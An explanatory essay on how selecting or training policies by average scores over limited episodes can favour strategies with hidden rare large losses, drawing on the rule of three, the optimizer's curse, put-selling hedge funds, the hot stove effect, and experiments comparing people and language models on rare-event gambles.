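# How scoring on finite samples can favor policies with hidden tail risk

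## What a score from a limited number of episodes can and cannot show

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a neural network that steers a simulated car, a trading desk's standing instructions, or a few lines of handwritten code. People usually score a policy by running it for a number of episodes, each a complete trial from start to scored outcome, and averaging the results. This works well when episodes resemble one another. But if a policy has a small chance of a very large loss, a short run of episodes will probably contain no such loss, and the score won't reflect the risk.

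Scores are used both to choose between policies and to train them. Selection means scoring several finished candidates and keeping the best. Gradient training, the usual way of training neural networks, changes a single policy in many small steps, using recent scores to set the direction of each step. Both procedures are optimizers that search for higher scores using only the scored episodes. An old worry is that such optimizers end up favoring policies that earn a little more each time but risk a rare disaster. This claim is stronger than saying that short tests miss rare disasters, and most of the disagreement is about whether the stronger claim also holds.

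### Two policies and 100 episodes

Suppose a safe policy receives a reward of exactly 1.0 in every episode. A risky policy receives 1.2, but in each episode it also has a 1/1,000 chance of losing 500. Its true average is 1.2 − 500/1,000 = 0.7, so the safe policy is the better choice for long-term use. The risky policy's extra 0.2 in ordinary episodes is the premium, a small steady gain it gets by accepting hidden tail exposure, which is a chance of a very large loss that does not appear in the scored episodes.

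Suppose each policy is scored on 100 independent episodes. The risky policy avoids disaster in each episode with probability 0.999, so it avoids disaster in all 100 with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. When it does, it has a clean record (a set of scored episodes with no disaster) and scores 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the safe policy. In nearly all other tests, exactly one disaster occurs and the score drops to −3.8, and no test of this length can give a score close to the risky policy's expected 0.7.

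A longer test helps, though somewhat unevenly. One disaster in n episodes lowers the score by 500/n, which exceeds the premium of 0.2 only when n is below 2,500.

| Episodes | Chance of a clean record | Chance that the risky policy outscores the safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 2,400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2,600 | 7% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 1% |

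The jump between 2,400 and 2,600 episodes is real, because past 2,500 a single disaster no longer cancels the premium. A risky policy that has had one disaster, when two or three would be expected, therefore still comes out ahead. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study of how to test trained agents, reports the same unevenness in its estimates of failure rates. When the number of episodes is on the order of one over the failure rate, adding more does not steadily improve accuracy.

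### How much a clean record rules out

If the probability of a disaster in one episode is p, the chance of n episodes in a row without one is (1−p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), so it depends only on the length of the test relative to 1/p. The chance of a clean record is still about 37% after 1/p episodes, about 14% after 2/p, and about 5% after 3/p.

Usually the tester knows that all n episodes were clean but does not know the disaster rate p. The convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value satisfies (1−p)^n = 0.05, or n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". After 100 clean episodes, that limit is about 3%, thirty times the rate of the risky policy in the example.

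Solving the same equation for n gives the test length needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event: n = ln(1−0.95)/ln(1−p). *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a small drug trial, used this formula to plan for side effects that its investigators expected in 6% of patients, and arrived at 48.4 patients. For a disaster rate of 1/1,000, the tester of the risky policy needs 2,995 episodes. Even then, one disaster may not be enough to change the ranking, as the table shows.

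*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety evidence, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says regulators require it for side effects not observed during a drug's trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applies the rule to surgeons' claims of zero mortality in their series of operations.

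Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, and being reasonably confident of that requires at least 100 million miles of test driving. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

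However, an upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate, and it does little to help a tester choose between the two policies. Suppose a cautious tester assumes the risky policy has the full 3% failure rate that 100 clean episodes allow. Its average is then 1.2 − 15 = −13.8. But the safe policy also has 100 clean episodes, and the data give the tester no reason to treat it differently, so its average is 1.0 − 15 = −14.0. The risky policy still scores higher by the same 0.2.

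Statisticians have criticized the rule for related reasons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that it is awkward for comparing treatments, because it stops being simple once one of them has a recorded event, and people who then mix methods get incoherent comparisons. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using 95% upper limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. It proposes starting from everything known beforehand about the rate (a "prior") and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020), a former option trader who writes on extreme events, objects that this method needs a reliable prior, which is seldom available, and that no technique can create information that isn't there.

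Both points seem right. If the tester knows that the risky policy earns its extra 0.2 by driving faster, the tester can and should count that against it. But in the clean record itself, the two policies differ only by that 0.2, which makes the risky policy look better.

### Negative skew, and why the typical score is too high

A payoff made of many small gains and a few large losses has negative skew. The standard measure, which *Weak Correlations of Stocks Future Returns* (2018) sets out for share returns, takes each outcome's distance from the mean, cubes it, averages the cubes, and divides by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing preserves the sign and magnifies the distant outcomes, so a long or fat tail on the side of losses produces a negative number. The risky policy has a skewness of about −32, compared with zero for a symmetric payoff. But computing the skewness from a clean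 record won't reveal this, because 100 outcomes of exactly 1.2 have no spread at all. Other measures of risk computed from that record miss the rare loss too, just as the average does.

If 1,000 testers each run the risky policy for 100 episodes, about 905 will report a score of 1.2, about 91 will report −3.8, and four or five will report −8.8 or worse. The expected average of these reports is 0.7, the policy's true value, so the score is unbiased. But about nine in ten testers will get a score that is too high, so a tester with only one report will most likely overestimate the policy's value.

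Taleb calls the sample mean "biased" in situations like this. That word is too strong for the two-policy example, but he is right that the record of a process exposed to sharp losses tends to overstate its performance. He gives the example of banks, which seem to make large profits outside a crisis and then occasionally lose everything and more. He therefore separates the mean observed in a record from the "shadow" mean implied by the underlying process, and tries to estimate the shadow mean by first estimating the shape of the whole distribution.

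Taleb is mainly concerned with a harder case than this one. The risky policy's loss is always 500, so several thousand episodes are enough to estimate its average reliably. In the fat-tailed processes he has in mind, the next loss may be much larger than any earlier one, and the average takes far longer to converge and may never do so.

A policy's score matches its expected score on average only if every score is counted. When someone keeps the best of many scores and discards the rest, that score tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

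### Missed exposure and drift

The example so far contains two separate failures, and arguments about short tests often run them together.

One problem is missed exposure, in which no disaster happens during the test and the risky policy scores the same as the safe one. If the risky policy's premium is removed, so that both policies earn 1.0 when nothing goes wrong, they tie in 90% of tests. A tester who breaks ties with a coin flip then picks the risky policy about 45% of the time. This is slightly better than choosing at random, because a disaster still counts against the risky policy when one occurs. Uesato and colleagues tried to rank 50 versions of a simulated humanoid by how often each one fell, but 36 of them never fell under ordinary random testing, so the results could not separate those 36.

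The other failure is drift, in which the search moves systematically toward riskier policies because they score better on the sample. With the premium restored, the tester picks the risky policy 90% of the time instead of 45%. The difference grows with the number of safe candidates. With nine safe policies and one risky one, a tester who breaks ties at random picks the risky one in about 9% of tests without the premium, but still in 90% with it.

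The premium can also be negative. A robot with poor balance may fall badly once in 1,000 episodes and lose points by wobbling in all the others. If such a policy scores 0.9 in ordinary episodes, the safe policy beats it in every test, even when no fall occurs. Drift therefore requires both a short sample and a positive premium. Whether the policies that people actually train or choose among have a positive premium is an empirical question.

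Telling the two failures apart requires a measure of the true disaster rate that does not come from the scores. It can come from a simulator with a known rate or from a much longer test (Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 episodes for each of the 50 humanoids). The experimenter can then compare the winners with the full pool of candidates. If the winners are about as dangerous as the average candidate, regardless of the number of candidates, the score has only failed to reflect the exposure. If there is drift, the winners would be more dangerous than the pool average, usually by a wider margin as the search gets larger, and the margin should shrink or reverse once the scored episodes contain enough disasters.

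Gradient training has no pool of policies, so the comparison is with the same policy at earlier steps. The sign of drift is a true disaster rate that climbs while the score improves. One training run is weak evidence, because a rate that the score does not influence may still rise by chance. Several independent runs that all climb would be much harder to dismiss. A policy that passes its test and later causes a disaster is evidence only of hidden exposure, which either failure could have produced.

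There are three positions on what happens in practice. The first is that short records favor policies with hidden losses. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue this about people. They say that someone who shares in the gains, bears none of the losses and is judged only on past performance has an incentive to hide risk in the left tail. The second position is nearly the opposite, that experience makes learners too cautious. The third is that the main problem is the score, which omits or undercounts a harm that did occur in the test, and that the length of the record is secondary.

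## The case that short records select for hidden losses

The view that short records favor hidden losses comes mainly from finance, where investors must judge managers on a few years of returns. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, an essay written during that year's banking crisis, Taleb (2008) points out that banks pay executives for short-term results, while the banks' potential losses can take far longer to appear. An executive can therefore get rich at a bank that loses money in the long run. Taleb mentions a friend who bought a leveraged package of subprime loans after hearing that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe."

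Choosing policies by score can select ones that lose money, even when every score is accurate for the period it covers and unbiased over many repetitions. The argument starts with a general fact about picking the best of several scores, then adds the effect of negative skew.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a tester scores several policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is unbiased, as in the two-policy example. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the tester should still expect the winner to be worse than its score.

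The proof is short. The winning score is at least as high as whatever the truly best policy scored in the same test, so on average it is at least that policy's true value. But the winner's own true value can't be higher than the best policy's. Therefore:

average winning score ≥ true value of the best policy ≥ average true value of the winner

The gap is strictly positive whenever another policy sometimes outscores the best one, even if the scores aren't independent. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a similar result for machine-learning models that share a validation set.

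The overestimate can be large. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error. The overestimate also grows with the number of candidates. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) considers funds whose managers have no skill and whose true Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of returns) is zero. The highest measured ratio averages 1.16 among five such funds and 2.04 among thirty.

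Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found the same effect, under another name, in a realistic setting. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. A popular evaluation method, which uses a model to predict how people would have fared in other cities, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. All but two of the 55 papers they sampled from *Management Science* relied on this method.

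However, an ordinary optimizer's curse harms the estimate more than the choice. The chosen option tends to do worse than its score, but the scores still help the tester choose. When the three options are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler find that the option with the highest score is the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick.

### What negative skew adds

A record with no disasters overstates a policy's true value by the expected loss from disasters, which is the disaster rate times the size of the loss. The error is therefore largest for the most dangerous policies. If those policies also earn more in ordinary episodes, a tester who picks the highest score will tend to pick the policy with the largest error.

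An example with twenty policies, numbered 1 to 20, shows how strong the effect can be. Policy i earns 1 + 0.02i in an ordinary episode and has an i/10,000 chance of losing 500. Its true value is 1 + 0.02i − 0.05i, or 1 − 0.03i, so each step up the list raises the ordinary payoff by 0.02 but lowers the true value by 0.03. Policy 1 is the best at 0.97, policy 20 is the worst at 0.40, and a policy drawn at random is worth about 0.69 on average.

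With 100 episodes per policy, one disaster lowers a score by 5, while the ordinary payoffs differ by at most 0.38. The winner is therefore the highest-numbered policy with no disasters in its record. Policy 20 avoids disaster in 82% of searches and wins whenever it does. Policy 19 wins another 15% of searches, and policy 18 wins most of the rest. The winner's true value averages 0.41, which is lower than the average for a policy picked at random.

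| Episodes per policy | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Winner's disasters per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.41 | about 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.32 | 0.52 | about 16 |
| 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.81 | about 6 |
| Random pick, no scoring | n/a | 0.69 | 10.5 |

Perhaps most surprisingly, selection still does worse than chance at 1,000 episodes (the middle row), even though the average policy has about one disaster in its record and policy 20 has about two. With twenty candidates, a few of the riskier ones will usually have been lucky, and the winner comes from that group.

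By 5,000 episodes the drift has reversed. Each disaster now lowers a policy's score by only 0.1, but policy 20 has about ten of them, and the average winner (with ties broken at random) is safer than the pool. Its score is still about 0.26 too high. The optimizer's curse therefore outlasts the drift, and an inflated winning score does not by itself show that the search has moved toward risk.

The usual remedies for the curse do little to stop selection from favoring hidden losses. A tester can re-score the winner on 100 fresh episodes, which gives an unbiased estimate, but if the winner is policy 20, the fresh record will again be clean 82% of the time. Other methods calculate the bias and subtract it. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) developed one in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, and on a 40-asset portfolio problem with 100 data points, it came much closer to the true performance than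 the raw average did. But corrections like this, and rankings by a lower confidence bound (the low end of what the data allow), rely on variation in the recorded outcomes, which a clean record of constant payoffs doesn't have.

### Conditions for drift

The twenty-policy example depends on four assumptions, and changing any of them changes the result.

The drift occurs only if disasters are rare relative to the sample, as the table shows. They don't have to be very rare, since the drift persisted even when records contained an average of one disaster each.

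As with two policies, this effect requires riskier policies to earn more in ordinary episodes. If they earned the same as safer ones, policies with clean records would only tie, and if they earned less, the search would favor safer policies. For example, if policy i earned 1 − 0.02i in ordinary episodes, policy 1 would win 99% of the time.

For this to happen, the search must also include exposed policies. If it covers only policies 1 to 5, the lowest true value it can select is 0.85. If the list continues to policy 100 under the same formula, the winner of a 100-episode search has an average true value of about −1.95, while its average score rises to nearly 3. Widening the search lowers the winner's true value in this example, which matters for procedures that generate their own candidates, such as self-improvement loops for language models.

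A short record tends to overstate a policy's value only when the skew is negative. Taleb contrasts a bank, which faces almost only bad surprises, with a biotech company, whose surprises are mostly good. The biotech company's past results probably understate its true average, because the record is unlikely to include the rare success. In a mirror image of the previous section's two-policy example, a venture policy earns 0.8 in ordinary episodes and has a 1/1,000 chance of winning 500. Its true value is 1.3, but in 90% of 100-episode tests it loses to a safe policy that always earns 1.0, so a search that relies on short records will usually be too cautious.

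The mirror-image claim, that short records select against rare large gains, holds well for two policies but not for twenty. Suppose policy i, for i from 1 to 20, earns 1 − 0.02i per episode and has an i/10,000 chance of winning 500. In searches that run each policy for 100 episodes, at least one policy will hit its jackpot 88% of the time, and a policy that does will be selected. Choosing the highest score favors rare good luck whenever the pool is large enough to contain some, while rare bad luck only removes a candidate and leaves others with clean records to choose from.

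### A fund that sells crash insurance

Lo, a finance professor at MIT, used put options to show how easily an investor can follow a policy with these properties in a real market. A put pays its buyer if a price falls below an agreed level, the strike, by an agreed date. The seller collects a fee at the start and owes nothing unless the price falls that far, so selling puts is much like selling insurance.

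Lo invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners, which starts with $10 million and only sells puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The strikes are about 7% below the market, and the options last up to three months. He calculated what the fund would have earned at actual market prices. In December 1991, for example, with the index at 387, the fund sells 2,300 puts with a strike of 360. By March the index is at 411, so the puts expire worthless, and the fund keeps the fee and sells more.

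| January 1992 to December 1999 | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The fund did lose 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, after Russia defaulted on its debt. But it gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and ended the year up 87.3%, so an investor looking at annual returns would have seen nothing wrong. Lo argues that the fund required no skill and that very few investors would pay hedge-fund fees for it if they knew what it was doing. His calculation doesn't establish what the strategy is worth in the long run, and he chose eight years in which the index more than quadrupled.

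A natural response is to correct the Sharpe ratio for skew and for the length of the record. One common correction widens the margin of error. If S is the ratio per period, n the number of periods, γ the skewness and κ the kurtosis (a measure of how fat the tails are, equal to 3 for a normal distribution), the squared standard error is roughly:

(1 − γS + (κ − 1)S²/4) / (n − 1)

Negative skew, fat tails and a short record all make the ratio less certain, but correcting for them changes almost nothing for Lo's fund. Lo's 96 printed monthly returns have a skewness of about +0.25, because the rebound of late 1998 outweighs the losses before it. The tails are fat, with a kurtosis near 9, but the fund's monthly ratio of 0.56 is still more than four standard errors above zero. The fund sells crash insurance, yet it passes a test designed to detect negative skew because its record doesn't include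 the crash that would produce the skew.

Waiting for more data is not a very practical alternative. Lo calculates that an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate, with a standard error of one percentage point, the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years.

### Copying a track record without skill

Lo's fund is one example, with a particular strategy and record. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) proved more generally that a manager with no skill can probably match any skilled manager's record for years, without knowing how the skilled manager does it.

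An earlier draft by Foster and Young explains the method through a manager named Oz, who raises $100 million.

1. Oz sells contracts that each pay $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. A fair price for each is $100,000.
2. He puts all the money, including what he received for the contracts, into Treasury bills yielding 4%. He sells about 111 contracts, the most he can fully cover, and so holds about $111 million.
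3. In 90% of cases the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. In the other 10% Oz pays out $111 million and has about $4.5 million left.

On average the fund earns about what Treasury bills alone would have earned. But in nine years out of ten it reports a gain of 15.5%, and it has a 59% chance of going five years without a crash. With the usual fees, 2% of assets a year plus 20% of gains above the benchmark, Oz can expect to make over $19 million over those five years.

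More generally, suppose a manager with w dollars wants to multiply the fund by x over and above the benchmark. The manager sells contracts at a price of v = 1 − 1/x per dollar of payout. The fund can cover q dollars of payout if w + vq = q, which gives q = w/(1 − v) = xw. If the contracts expire worthless, the fund holds xw, the target, and if they pay out, it holds nothing. At a fair price the fund survives with probability 1/x, so its expected value is still w. Repeating this each period produces any chosen series of excess returns x₁, x₂, …, x_T with probability at least 1/(x₁x₂⋯x_T). For ten years at 10% above the benchmark, this lower bound is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%.

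Foster and Young estimate that the mimic's expected fees on a $100 million fund over those ten years are somewhat more than $40 million. A skilled manager with the same record would earn more than $80 million. They then consider several changes to the contract to keep mimics out.

Many funds already pay the bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This doesn't help, because the mimic's fund reaches a new peak every year until it crashes.

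Deferring the bonus for ten years reduces the mimic's expected pay but doesn't remove the incentive. If the fund survives, it will have grown to $352 million and the bonus will be $43.3 million. Foster and Young call the $43.3 million the expected value of the bonus, but their formula gives the payment if the fund survives. The chance of survival is 38.6%, so the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, which, with ten years of management fees, is still a large reward for no skill.

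Suppose a manager has to deposit D dollars and forfeits the money if the fund crashes. Any deposit large enough to drive out the mimics also drives out the skilled managers. Let G be the total growth from excess returns (2.59 over ten years at 10%) and F the fee for achieving it. A skilled manager could privately invest the deposit and turn it into GD, so running the fund is worthwhile only if F > D(G − 1). The mimic has no such alternative. It collects F with probability 1/G and otherwise loses D, so taking part is worthwhile if F/G > D(1 − 1/G). Multiplying both sides by G gives F > D(G − 1), the same condition as for the skilled manager. This calculation assumes that the mimic cares only about expected earnings, although a more cautious one could spread the risk by running several funds under different names. Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* reaches the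 same conclusion for contracts that take back past bonuses.

These remedies fail because they all depend on the record, and the mimic's record matches the skilled manager's until the crash. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need to show investors how they earn their returns and what risks they take. An investor who could see Oz's contracts would know that the fund has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, even if it had gone a decade without a crash.

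An investor who can see a fund's positions may still miss its tail risk. Lo describes a second fund that sells no options. It holds 500 stocks, buying more of each when its price falls and selling when it rises. These trades reproduce the payoff of having sold a put on each stock, though to a casual reader the fund's weekly reports look like ordinary bargain hunting. To see the risk, the investor has to know what the fund owns today and work out how it would behave in a crash. Similarly, inspecting a policy can reveal hidden tail exposure that its scores don't, but only if the inspector can tell what the policy would do in episodes that haven't happened.

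### Hedge funds as a group

Foster and Young's theorem is about what managers could do. In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) compared broad indices of actual hedge fund returns before fees, from 1996 to 2010, with simple strategies that sell an S&P 500 put every month. The strikes averaged between 4% and 13% below the market. Lo's strategy used about three and a half times as much leverage as the one that best matched the funds.

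The put-selling strategies closely tracked the funds. Both fell in 1998 and 2008, stayed flat after the internet bubble, and rose in good years. Standard models that treat fund returns as a mix of ordinary market risks left 7 to 10 percentage points a year unexplained, which an investor might attribute to skill. The put-selling strategies accounted for all of the funds' average return.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because Jurek and Stafford chose the leverage of each strategy to match the funds' average return. Put selling explained a little over half of the quarter-to-quarter variation, while the standard models explained 68% to 82%. Adding put selling to those models made no statistically reliable difference. The advantage of put selling is in bad periods, when hidden tail exposure would show up, but fifteen years contain only a few of those.

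The study makes it plausible that hedge funds as a group collect a premium for crash risk. It does not establish whether investors' habit of chasing good records produced this exposure. Jurek and Stafford give reasons for it that don't involve selection. For example, funds that bet on announced mergers lose money when the deals fall through, and more deals fall through when the stock market drops. To test whether selection contributed, one would have to compare the funds that attracted money with those that didn't. The indices also tend to omit funds that have closed, which makes the industry's record look better than its history. Jurek and Stafford cite an estimate that including closed funds lowers the average return by 4.42 percentage points a year.

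### Intent and fair pay

Foster and Young argue that a fund manager's intent makes no difference to investors. A con artist and a manager who sincerely but wrongly expects to beat the market have the same reason to take the risk, and they produce the same losses. This answers one objection to applying the argument outside finance, that a fund manager may know what risk the fund is hiding while an optimizer does not. The twenty-policy example doesn't even require an incentive to take the risk, because the tester only compares averages.

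But knowledge does help in finding the exposed policy. Oz knows where the premium is and can build a fund around it in a day, because he can get whatever exposure he wants in the options market. A blind search has to find such a policy by trial and error, and in many settings there may be none within reach, or none that earns a premium. The finance examples meet the conditions for drift almost by design, but in other settings someone has to check whether those conditions hold.

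The other objection is that the premium may be fair pay for bearing risk. Lo notes that reinsurance is a respectable business, in which firms take on catastrophe risk knowing the possible losses and holding reserves to cover them. Jurek and Stafford lean toward a similar view of hedge funds. They estimate that an endowment with a large share of its money in hedge funds should demand 6.9% to 8.7% a year for this kind of risk, against about 3% under the usual model. By that standard, investors fell slightly short of breaking even after fees, though the shortfall was too small to be statistically reliable. Taleb, however, thinks banks were paid far too little. Using International Monetary Fund loss estimates, he says the crisis of 2007–2008 seems to have cost the banking system more than it had ever earned by taking risks, a rough comparison made before anyone knew the final losses.

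In the twenty-policy example, each step up the list adds 0.05 to the expected loss from disasters but only 0.02 to the ordinary payoff, so the example assumes that the extra payoff doesn't make up for the added risk. If the payoff rose by 0.05 per step, all twenty policies would be worth exactly 1.0 on average. If it rose by 0.08, policy 20 would be the best. Yet a 100-episode search picks policy 20 in 82% of cases under all three assumptions, and its average winner is worth 0.41, 1.0 and 1.59 respectively. Only someone who knows the disaster rate can tell whether the search's preference for riskier policies is a mistake.

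## The case that learning from experience makes learners too cautious

In the examples so far, a tester runs every candidate for the same number of episodes, regardless of the early results. Most learners choose their own next trial, so they collect less evidence about options that have gone badly. Someone who gets food poisoning at a restaurant, for example, usually stops eating there and doesn't find out how often its food makes people sick. Some psychologists and economists argue that this pushes learners away from risk, the opposite of drift.

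### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that ordinary learning could make a learner cautious and resistant to change even if the learner had no dislike of risk. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on any stove lid again, even a cold one. People usually attribute such caution and resistance to change to personality or culture.

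Learners become too cautious because they correct overestimates more often than underestimates. If early luck makes an option look better than it is, the learner keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake from further results. But if early luck makes it look worse, the learner stops choosing it and never sees the results that would have changed its mind. As a result, the average final estimate across many learners is too low.

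Earlier models of the effect assumed that a bad impression could lead the learner to avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect also arises when the learner only tries the option less often, like a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another. His main example has three steps.

1. A learner tries an option twice. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the option's true value is 0.
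2. If the two payoffs average more than 0, the learner tries the option ten more times. Otherwise it tries the option once more.
3. The learner then averages all the payoffs it has seen.

A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 ends up with an average estimate of 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the early luck. A learner who starts at −1 ends up with an average estimate of −2/3, because it sees only one new result. The two starts are equally likely, but the low start leaves a larger error, so the errors don't cancel. Over all possible starts, the final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero.

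More generally, suppose the learner starts with k trials and then takes h more after a good start or l more after a bad one. If σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, the average error is:

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

The error grows in proportion to σ, so learners underestimate variable options the most. It disappears if h and l are equal and becomes positive if the learner investigates bad starts more thoroughly than good ones.

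Denrell proves that learners' average estimate of an option's payoff is too low for any payoff distribution, as long as better first impressions lead to more trials. Ideal Bayesian learners, who take the amount of evidence into account, are right on average, but with normal payoffs and a normal prior, most of them still end up rating the option below the prior average. Online reviews have a similar problem, because few shoppers buy a badly reviewed product and post the better reviews that might correct its rating.

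Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found the same bias in ε-greedy, a simple and widely used learning algorithm. It keeps a running average for each option, usually picks the option with the highest average, and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose one option always pays 0 and another pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, and the algorithm has no explicit penalty for risk. But Haupt and Narayanan prove that if the random picks become rarer but never stop, the probability of choosing the safe option approaches 100%.

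While the risky lever's average is positive, the algorithm pulls it in almost every round, so the average keeps moving and eventually falls below zero. After that, the algorithm pulls the lever only when it picks at random, and the average can stay negative for a very long time. In simulations with asymmetric payoffs, the algorithm still favored the safe option, though not completely. Haupt and Narayanan warn that a lender using such an algorithm could turn away groups with more variable credit histories even if those groups repay just as much on average.

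Two corrections have been proposed for this excess caution. One gives more weight to results from actions that the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action it has rarely tried. The bonus sends the learner back to an option that first gave a bad result, which helps only if that result was misleading.

The hot stove effect discourages fewer learners when the risk is hidden. With symmetric payoffs, about half of all learners start with a bad impression. But most learners who try the risky policy from the two-policy example 100 times will have a clean record and no reason to stop. Denrell's result for the average learner still applies to the risky policy's asymmetric payoffs, but his proof that most learners underestimate an option requires symmetric ones.

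### People who choose from experience

Experiments on human choice seem to contradict the hot stove effect. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a set of choices between two options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to sample the payoffs before making one choice for real money.

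One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse because its average loss is 3.2. Among students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The second group behaved as if the rare loss counted for less than its probability warranted. Barron and Erev had found a similar pattern in 2003 among people who made repeated choices and learned from the payoffs.

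Much of this comes from small samples. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or around seven times per button. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In another problem, which had a gain at the same 10% rate, 18 of 25 students never saw the gain. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the event was bad, these students chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for students who had seen it at least as often as expected.

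Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that small samples explain almost the whole effect. They reanalyzed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of decisions from description, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In a new experiment, 46 students' probability estimates closely matched the frequencies they had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this reading, many students had never seen the danger and others had seen it too rarely, so they weren't dismissing a danger they knew about.

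*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that sampling error does not fully explain why people underweight rare events. Experiments in which people see the rare event many times should help settle this.

### People and language models on the same gambles

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment with 110 people and two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between the same two options for 100 rounds. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the gamble paid 1 point with 90% probability and otherwise lost 10, for an average of −0.1. A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble lost 1 point with 90% probability and otherwise paid 10, for an average of +0.1.

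| | Chose the gamble with a rare loss | Chose the gamble with a rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74–85% | 14–16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82–90% | 33–49% |

The ranges cover two ways of giving the models their history, either as an ongoing chat or as a full list of past results in every prompt.

After each round, participants saw what both options had paid. This rules out the hot stove effect, because someone who avoided the gamble still found out how it was doing. The feedback also makes sampling error a less convincing explanation. A typical participant saw about ten large losses. Someone who kept exact averages would have a 45% chance of still preferring the gamble after 100 rounds, but participants chose it 71% of the time and still favored it in the last 20 rounds, which supports Barron and Ursino.

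The language models' choices looked similar to people's overall but seemed to have a simpler cause. The models mostly picked whichever option had done better in the previous round. After a loss of 10, they usually avoided the gamble for one round, then went back to it. A rule based only on the last round would pick this gamble 90% of the time. Across the four tasks in the study, that rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's. People were least wary of the gamble three rounds after a large loss and then grew warier, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns in the results.

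Newer models don't all behave this way. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models single choices between two options, described either by their probabilities or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to reason through problems, chose roughly as if they were maximizing the average payoff. When given only past payoffs, they stayed fairly close to this standard, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and most of the smaller open reasoning models moved far from it. The study used only three basic pairs of options and no repeated choices, so it isn't a direct repeat of the 2025 experiment, but it suggests that extreme reliance on the latest result is not a fixed feature of language models.

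### Exposure first, caution later

Accounting for time reconciles the two lines of research. Suppose 1,000 learners start with the same risky policy. Each uses it until its first disaster (a loss of 500, with a 1/1,000 chance per trial), then switches permanently to the safe policy.

| Trials | Learners still using the risky policy | Disasters so far | Expected disasters if nobody switched |
|---|---|---|---|
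| 100 | 905 | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 950 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | almost none | 1,000 | 10,000 |

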